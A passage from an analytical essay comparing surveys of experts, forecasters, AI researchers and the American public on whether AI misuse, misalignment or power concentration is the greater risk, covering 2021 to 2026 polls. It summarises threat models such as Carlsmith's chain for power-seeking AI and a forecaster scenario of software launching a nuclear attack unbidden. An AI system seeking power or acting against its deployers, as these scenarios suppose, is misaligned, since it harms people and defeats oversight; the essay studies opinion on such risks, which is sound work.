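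The 69% figure also doesn't show that specialists had moved from misalignment to misuse, because the published results give no figures for how estimates of the other scenarios had changed. Many of these researchers may have switched from Bostrom's version of misalignment to Christiano's.

### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a shorter survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, DeepMind, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them (about 38%) replied.

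Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. He also asked how likely that outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted or intended, which is nearly the definition of misalignment. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent gave about 2% to both, and another gave 98% and 96%.

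These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2020 survey. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had also asked for the total probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse and war, and the median answer was 10%. Misalignment is only part of that total, but Bensinger's respondents gave it a median probability three times as high.

It is unlikely that specialists had become so much more worried in nine months, because the surveys differed in several other ways:

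- **Sample.** Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in 2020. The MIRI staff gave a median of 70% for the second question. This explains only a little of the gap, because the median was still 26% without them and the people who named no employer.
- **Answer format.** The 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought that this made low answers seem more normal. His own survey let people write any number.
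- **Influence.** Bensinger had been considering a survey for a while, and decided to go ahead after a forum debate in which he criticised an analysis that gave a low probability to a class of AI risks. He acknowledged that respondents who had followed the debate, or knew his views, might have given higher answers.
- **Wording.** "Drastically less than it could have been" may sound milder than "existential catastrophe". One respondent answered 50% to the second question but said that a narrower reading would make it about 15%.

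In 2017, Bensinger wrote that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value because of unsolved technical safety problems. When he asked nearly the same question in 2021, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations (58%) gave it more than a 10% chance. He thought that the difference partly reflected a change in the field, but it also made him doubt his original guess. Without a survey from 2017, it is impossible to tell how much the field changed and how far off his guess was.

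Bensinger's survey doesn't show how respondents ranked misalignment against misuse, because he didn't ask about misuse. One respondent also noted that the people who deploy an AI system may have terrible intentions, in which case the world could be better off if the system disobeyed them. This respondent answered 56% to the second question, assuming it meant AI doing something bad for the future, but would have answered 38% if taking the words literally. The literal wording excludes a system that helps a tyrant take over as the tyrant intended.

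### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Both surveys asked people who had chosen to work on AI risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, also included superforecasters, most of whom did not work in that field. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons and other threats, first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons.

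Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives the medians below. A "catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
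| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that months of debate barely narrowed the gap, even among the most active participants and despite bonuses for persuading others. A follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together concerned experts who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% and sceptics who put it at 0.12%. Again, neither side changed its estimate much.

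The experts in the tournament were not typical of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The organisers couldn't check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so on the long-range questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. Among both experts and superforecasters, the best predictors gave lower estimates of the risk, and Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That might be a reason to trust the lower estimates, but superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

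By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the AI experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute found that participants who did better on the short-range questions overall were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks.

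The superforecasters were optimistic only partly because they underestimated AI progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered this later survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

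### What the forecasters were picturing

Forecasters in the tournament answered questions about deaths caused by AI, whatever the reason. They could count deaths from a plague that terrorists designed with AI as well as from one that a misaligned system designed. The medians therefore can't show whether forecasters feared misuse or misalignment more.

The participants' written arguments suggest they were mostly thinking about misalignment. Hadshar groups these arguments under six questions, including whether advanced AI would have any incentive to kill people, whether it would be misaligned, and whether humans would give it control of critical systems. None of the six is about people deliberately using AI to do harm. One team imagined a military cyberweapon designed to start a nuclear war, but in that team's scenario the software launched the attack without its makers' knowledge.

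The background material may have encouraged this focus. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and it cited Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith calculated the risk by 2070 as a chain of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan and understand their situation (65%).
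2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%. Carlsmith then allowed for the chance that people would regain control, which lowered the probability of an existential catastrophe to about 5%. He deliberately left out cases in which AI empowers "human actors in the wrong ways", so his figure covers only misalignment. One participant recalled that about an eighth of their team had used Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. If so, those forecasters answered a question about every kind of AI catastrophe with an estimate for misalignment alone.

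The tournament gave more information on how AI compared with other threats. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). The participants at Oxford in 2008 had also ranked AI much higher as a cause of extinction than as a cause of smaller disasters.

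The forecasters' spending choices did not depend only on the size of the risks. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. When they asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second. The superforecasters may have thought that AI was more neglected than nuclear weapons but deserved less money overall. None of these questions separated spending on misalignment from spending on misuse.

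The focus on deaths also left out much of what the 2020 survey had covered. Several teams argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in the Sahara or remote parts of Papua New Guinea. That is a good reason to lower estimates of extinction risk, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems, or a dictator who controls them, could rule the survivors.

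## 2023 and 2024: AI researchers at large rate misuse above wrong goals

Most people who build AI systems don't work on AI safety, and their worries may differ from those of safety specialists. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers at large in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal, and offered them $50 each. Of those it reached, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

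### Eleven scenarios

About half of the respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. This is the order in which Grace and colleagues chart them, from most concern to least:

| Place | Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
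| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| 6 | Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People spend time with AI and less with each other | over 30% |
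| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | over 30% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | over 30% |

The two misalignment scenarios rank seventh and tenth. Grace and colleagues show their shares only as bars in the chart, without exact figures, but both must lie between 30% and 71%, the lowest figure in the top five. The tenth-placed scenario probably concerned fewer than half of respondents, since the ninth drew 47%.

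The top five scenarios include risks other than misuse. The one about dangerous groups is clearly misuse, but the one about authoritarian rulers is concentration of power. People spread most deepfakes deliberately, but a chatbot can also spread falsehoods by mistake. Respondents weren't told who was behind the manipulation in the second scenario, so some may have pictured government propaganda and others an AI system acting on its own.

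The thirty-year limit probably lowered concern about wrong goals. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, whereas respondents collectively thought machines had only an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. Many also doubted that AI systems would seek power. In another part of the survey, about 650 people judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance, and Carlsmith's argument for existential risk depends on that trait. Respondents could therefore have ranked the wrong-goals scenarios low because they thought them unlikely, while agreeing that they would be terrible.

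### The extinction questions

AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, at random. These are the results from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), with the last column from Grace and colleagues:

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
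| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The first question covers losing control of AI along with other routes, so the event in the second question can't be more probable than the event in the first. Yet the second question's median was twice as high. No respondent was inconsistent, because each saw only one version, but the two medians can't both accurately measure what AI researchers believe.

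A difference of only four percentage points between the groups was enough to double the median, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. In the first group, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median was 5%. In the second group, 51% did, so the median was 10%. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. However, Grace and colleagues had also found medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, when the groups were much smaller, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

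The wording may also matter, because "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives respondents a way for AI to end humanity, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of one. If so, a question about terrorists or dictators using AI might also have drawn higher estimates than the general question, but AI Impacts didn't ask one. Its survey therefore shows that these researchers take loss of control seriously as a cause of extinction, but not whether they think misalignment is more likely than misuse to cause it.

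Respondents also gave lower estimates when they had to consider good outcomes as well. For one question, they were told to assume that machines able to do every task better than humans would exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", well below the 16.2% average for the general extinction question, although the assumption should have raised their estimate. The median was 5% for both questions.

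None of these estimates contradicts the concern ratings, because a question about extinction takes deepfakes and other survivable harms out of the comparison.

### What changed between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts has asked several questions in almost the same words since 2016, so its surveys are some of the best evidence on whether AI researchers have changed their minds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
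| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI in 2023 do not seem to have made the surveyed researchers more afraid. Nearly all the growth in support for safety research had already appeared in the 2022 survey, which closed on 3 August. By October 2023 support had risen only two more points, within the margin of error. Over the same period, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell, even though respondents overall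 now expected machines to match humans thirteen years sooner.

AI Impacts recruited new respondents each time, and in 2023 it added four venues to the original two. The extra venues probably made little difference, because authors who published there gave much the same answers as the others. The 2016 figure for safety research comes from only 167 people, but a rise of 19 points is too large to be chance. The earlier trend in fear of disaster is less certain, because a different team surveyed authors from the original two conferences in 2019 and found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. There may have been a dip that the steady 5% in the table doesn't show.

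The surveys also don't show why support for safety research grew between 2016 and 2022. AI systems improved greatly in those years, but people also wrote much more about the risks.

Researchers could support safety research without fearing misalignment, because AI Impacts defined it as any AI-related research mainly aimed at minimising AI's risks and included policy research among its examples. In 2023 half of the respondents also saw work on reducing bias among the examples, which made no significant difference to their answers. Respondents were asked whether society should do more than it was doing at the time. If society was already doing more by 2023, a researcher who answered "more" in both 2016 and 2023 wanted more effort in 2023 than in 2016.

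The questions about Stuart Russell's argument measure concern about misalignment more closely. Researchers in 2022 rated this problem as more important, more urgent and harder than researchers did in 2016, and the 2023 answers were similar to those from 2022. So concern about misalignment also seems to have grown before ChatGPT. But in 2023, 31% of respondents thought working on the problem now was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 30% thought it was less valuable.

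These surveys can't show whether misuse had overtaken misalignment or had always been ahead, because AI Impacts first used the list of eleven scenarios in 2023. The 2024 survey could help, but AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published the results, which Grace said were "coming soon" in the group's *FAQ* in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers for comparison with those of 241 AI models to the general extinction question.

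### Asking for one worry

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they disagree.

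They invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question. They sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table matches their categories to the three causes of catastrophe.

| Cause | Closest category | Upper limit with related categories |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use: 10.6% | 22.2%, adding misinformation (8.8%), manipulation (1.9%) and fraud (0.9%) |
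| Misalignment | Alignment and control: 4.0% | 12.0%, adding existential risk (3.4%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) |
| Concentration of power | Power concentration: 3.9% | 9.2%, adding profit-driven development (3.2%) and criticism of tech companies (2.1%) |

O'Donovan and colleagues published figures for each category but not these totals, which count an answer twice if it fell into two categories. Misuse comes first on both the narrow and the broad count. The gap is uncertain because some misinformation is accidental and some fears about "advanced AI" may not be about wrong goals.

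The table leaves out O'Donovan and colleagues' "misuse" category (9.9%) because they define it as incorrect or inappropriate use. That would cover a doctor who relies on a chatbot for a diagnosis it isn't good enough to make, which is careless but not malicious. But their sample answer describes AI as a powerful tool "which can be misused in the wrong hands", and that sounds deliberate. Karanam, the main person sorting the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific use, which left their meaning ambiguous. If all the respondents in this category meant deliberate harm, the share worried about malicious use would be as high as 20.5%.

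The number of categories also affects how rare a fear appears. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers worried most about existential risk, placing it sixteenth on their list. But they counted "alignment and control" separately, and many people worry about controlling advanced AI because they think it could be catastrophic. If no answer fell into both categories, the two combined would account for 7.4% and rank fourth, just ahead of job losses at 7.1%.

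Researchers' main worries also varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed that it was, though the survey left the term undefined. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype as their main worry (10% versus 2%).

### Researchers and the British public

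O'Donovan and colleagues had expected AI researchers to think very differently from the public. To check, they took a list of ways AI could harm people's lives from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. The researchers and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

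The researchers and the public disagreed much more about AI's benefits. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives at all, a view that fewer than 1% of researchers shared.

The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from the UK, although UK-based researchers did not answer substantially differently from the rest. Asking about "people's lives" also directs attention to everyday harms. Still, the agreement might surprise many researchers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

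### Does the single answer hide unlikely disasters?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the 3% figure and the variety of other worries that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Answers about a single top worry are weak evidence for this. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but most insure against it. Similarly, a researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity, the median in the AI Impacts survey, might still worry more about criminals using it next year.

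A rough comparison of the two surveys suggests that asking researchers for a single answer misses many who take misalignment seriously. In 2023, more than 30% of researchers thought each wrong-goals scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern. In 2024, at most 7.4% named alignment, control or existential risk as their top worry, less than a quarter of the 2023 share.

Asking for a single top worry also hides people who take misuse seriously. In one survey, 73% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI, about seven times the share who named malicious use as their top worry in the other survey. For false information, the shares were 86% and 8.8%, a factor of about ten. For misalignment, the factor could be anywhere from 4 to 18, because the exact ratings and the overlap between categories are unknown. There is no clear sign that asking for one top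 worry lowers the share for misalignment more than for misuse, though the two surveys questioned different people and their categories match only loosely.

Misuse also ranked above misalignment when researchers could rate every scenario as highly as they liked, so the survey format probably doesn't explain the 2024 ranking. But that ranking reflects worries about AI in general, and neither survey asked researchers to divide the probability of an existential catastrophe among its causes, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had asked safety specialists to do in 2020.

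### Did AI Impacts steer its respondents?

The AI Impacts survey drew the opposite criticism, that it made researchers look more worried about extinction than they are. After the 2023 results made headlines in January 2024, several researchers made this criticism in a Scientific American article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

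Other critics objected to the survey's sample and funding. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior researchers who get a lot of email would ignore the invitation, as she had. Some critics were suspicious because AI Impacts had received money from organisations that are linked to effective altruism and also fund work on existential risk.

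Grace told Scientific American that it was worth having at least one survey on whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

She gave a longer defence in the AI Impacts FAQ. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else, 5%.

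Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author. But the highly cited authors who did respond were no less worried, as 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among respondents who had spent at least twenty years in their field, the share was 48%.

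These are good reasons to doubt that worried people were heavily overrepresented in the survey. For comparison, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. The attendees' median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

Grace's defence is weaker against the charge that the questions themselves suggested the idea of extinction to respondents. People who have hardly thought about a subject are the most likely to be influenced by a question's wording, so their median of 5% could reflect suggestion as much as belief. Grace argued that someone who really meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. But in Karger's experiment with the public, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the question changed.

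Grace and colleagues cite some evidence of serious concern from outside AI Impacts, a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics. In it, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That question also mentions a disaster, but respondents could disagree without choosing a number, and 64% did.

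Grace conceded in the AI Impacts FAQ that it isn't clear what kind of disaster respondents had in mind. Some wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other problems. Van Erven made a similar complaint. This ambiguity matters more for comparing misuse with misalignment than the dispute over the 5% does, because only one of the three extinction questions named a cause.

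She also criticised the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Its response rate was about 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and they did not appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure bias from people choosing whether to respond. She added that they had thrown out about a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, and they accept that the people interested enough to answer may not be typical. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were 4.3% of those invited.

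Researchers in both surveys put misuse ahead of wrong goals, even though the surveys may have been biased in opposite directions. If the AI Impacts survey steered people towards extinction, that should have raised concern about AI systems with the wrong goals, yet these scenarios still came seventh and tenth. O'Donovan and colleagues are openly sceptical of the attention that existential risk receives, and their own judgement shaped the categories, which could have made misalignment look like a smaller worry than it was.

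## 2023 to early 2026: What the public feared after ChatGPT

Americans grew much more worried about AI in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center (2025) has repeatedly asked them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited, almost the same as a year earlier. By August 2023 the share was 52%.

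The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI then stopped rising. It was 51% in August 2024, even though the share who had heard "a lot" about AI had grown from 33% in 2023 to 40%, so further publicity did not by itself make people more worried.

Pew's question doesn't show what people feared. Many other polls asked about particular dangers, but few pollsters repeated their questions. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare. YouGov has two useful series: a question about extinction, first asked in April 2023, and a list of fifteen concerns, first used that August.

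### The extinction statement

Two open letters drew wide publicity in spring 2023. The first, in March, called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. The second, a one-sentence statement that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

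AI Impacts reviewed American polls that September and found that most people agreed with the statement. The statement didn't say how AI might cause extinction, so someone who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could support it as readily as someone who feared a misaligned superintelligence. In the same polls, the dangers most prominent in people's minds were misinformation and deepfakes, automation, and a group that included surveillance, loss of privacy and hacking. Losing control of AI was less prominent, as were autonomous weapons and bias.

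The statement doesn't seem to have caused a lasting rise in fear of extinction. YouGov had asked Americans before it appeared how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and has asked again several times since:

| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 46% |
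| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

Six months after the statement, concern was slightly lower than before it. Concern could have risen briefly over the summer and faded by November. The table can't show whether the March letter had an effect, because YouGov first asked the question after the letter came out.

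In YouGov's November 2023 poll, concern was still close to its April level. It later fell to a low of 36%, reported by MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. Part of this fall may be artificial, because YouGov changed how it selected and weighted respondents between early 2024 and March 2025. For example, it began balancing them on their 2024 vote as well as their 2020 vote. The method then stayed almost the same, so changes in method can't explain the eight-point recovery between March 2025 and the spring of 2026, which is also larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size.

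### Fifth of nine

Nearly half of Americans being concerned about extinction sounds as if they considered AI the greatest threat to humanity. They didn't. In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth:

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
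| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

In the bottom row, a quarter of Americans say they are concerned about aliens wiping out humanity. People can therefore answer "somewhat concerned" about any of these events without much belief that it will happen.

Naming a cause also seems to make people more concerned. Early in the same poll, before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general. But 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, which are only one way humanity could end. YouGov found a similar pattern in early 2026, when 41% were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. About a month later, 45% were concerned when the question named AI, though a gap that small could be chance.

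The order of the questions mattered less. In its first April poll, YouGov asked about the proposed pause, mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. Critics complained that this would frighten people. In the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did), and got the same 46%.

AI looks like a much smaller worry when people can pick only a few threats. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" was fifth again, with 16%. Two months earlier, 43% had been concerned about AI ending the human race, but a person can have that concern and still consider three other disasters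 more likely.

Worry about extinction also varies with age differently from worry about AI in general. In 2018, older Americans were much more likely than younger ones to call it very important to manage AI's challenges. In April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% versus 30%). Much of this gap reflects worry about extinction in general rather than about AI, because young adults were also more concerned about climate change, asteroids and aliens.

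### Fifteen concerns

In its other series, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in August 2023 how concerned they were about each of fifteen possible results of AI. Deepfakes came first, with 60% very concerned. They came first again when YouGov repeated the list in March 2025, with 85% at least somewhat concerned, and in *AI* (2026), the survey that ended on 2 April.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, Aug 2023 | Very concerned, Mar 2025 | Very concerned, spring 2026 | At least somewhat, Mar 2025 | At least somewhat, spring 2026 |
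|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 60% | 58% | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | – | 47% | 57% | 79% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 55% | 52% | 56% | 77% | 74% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% | 53% | 54% | 83% | 81% |
| Manipulation of behaviour | 53% | 48% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 50% | 46% | 52% | 76% | 75% |
| Less human creativity and drive | – | 44% | 50% | 78% | 78% |
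| Dependency on technology | – | 45% | 49% | 80% | 77% |
| Less face-to-face contact | – | 41% | 47% | 76% | 78% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | – | 43% | 46% | 74% | 74% |
| Replacement of jobs | 50% | 48% | 45% | 77% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | – | 42% | 44% | 70% | 72% |
| Worse mental health | 37% | 33% | 43% | 65% | 72% |
| Help for criminals | – | 40% | 39% | 72% | 69% |
| Reinforced social biases | 37% | 35% | 37% | 64% | 65% |

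Deepfakes and propaganda rank near the top of the public's fears about AI, but weapons ranked twelfth in 2026 and crime fourteenth. Specialists who worry about catastrophic misuse are mostly thinking of weapons and cyberattacks rather than deepfakes. In 2023, AI researchers put false information first, but most were also seriously concerned about dangerous groups making powerful tools.

Moral disapproval may help to explain the public's ranking. In another August 2023 poll, YouGov found that most people thought it was never acceptable to use AI for deepfakes in journalism (63%), impersonating someone's voice or appearance (59%) or persuasive political propaganda (57%). Someone who finds deepfakes disgraceful may say they are "very concerned" about them without expecting them to do more damage than a new weapon. Deepfakes are also familiar and already common.

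The two items closest to concentration of power ranked in the middle of the list. More people were very concerned about surveillance states (52%) than about the power of technology companies (46%).

None of the fifteen items describes misalignment. The closest is "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", which came second in 2026. But oversight can decline without any AI system having the wrong goals, as when an employer lets software reject job applicants and never checks the rejections. A respondent could have had this in mind, or military drones, or an AI takeover. The list therefore shows that more Americans are very concerned about losing oversight than about AI weapons, but not that they fear misalignment more than misuse.

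### Did fear of losing control grow faster?

Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Americans who were very concerned about losing human oversight rose by ten points, and this concern moved from sixth place to second among the fifteen items. The average rise was four points across all fifteen items and three points across the five clearest kinds of misuse (deepfakes, propaganda, manipulation, weapons and crime).

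There are reasons to be cautious about that rise. The share who were at least somewhat concerned about oversight hardly changed, so people who were already worried became more so. YouGov also showed each respondent only ten of the fifteen items in 2026, which left about 730 answers per item. With samples of this size, a change of up to about six points could be chance, and the largest changes among fifteen items are likely to be partly due to chance. Worry about mental health, which has nothing to do with control, also rose by ten points.

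Americans' fear of losing oversight of AI seems to have grown between 2023 and 2026 relative to their fear of being deceived. YouGov named the six items about which at least half of Americans were very concerned in August 2023. Losing oversight was not among them, so the share very concerned about it must have been below 50%, and by 2026 it was 57%. Over the same period, concern about deepfakes rose by three points, concern about propaganda rose by one, and concern about manipulation did not change. YouGov's article gave no 2023 figures for weapons or crime.

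Most other concerns were close to their 2023 levels. The rises since March 2025 were largely a recovery from a dip, as with the extinction question. General attitudes followed a similar pattern. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found in March 2024 that 44% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society. In June 2025, YouGov reported that this share had risen steadily from 34% in December 2024 to 47%. In the spring of 2026 it was 46%.

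The recovery is hard to attribute to evidence that AI was becoming more powerful, because the public did not think it was. In March 2024 and again in the spring of 2026, YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals at 22 tasks a decade later. AI systems improved enormously between the two surveys, but the share expecting AI to be better at translating languages fell from 57% to 45%, and at creating software from 44% to 37%. The share didn't rise by more than three points for any task. Between March 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was at least somewhat likely to become so, fell from 60% to 54%, while concern about extinction rose by eight points.

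YouGov didn't ask people why they were concerned, so they may have been reacting to what AI was doing rather than to how clever it was, or to news coverage, or to politics. But worries as different as deepfakes, surveillance and less face-to-face contact all rose by five or six points, which suggests that a general shift in mood caused much of the change.

Jobs are the exception. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 70% of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Yet the share who told YouGov they were very concerned about AI replacing jobs fell from 48% to 45%. People can come to think a harm is more likely without becoming more worried about it, so polls about expectations and polls about concern can show opposite trends.

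### Polls that cannot rank misuse

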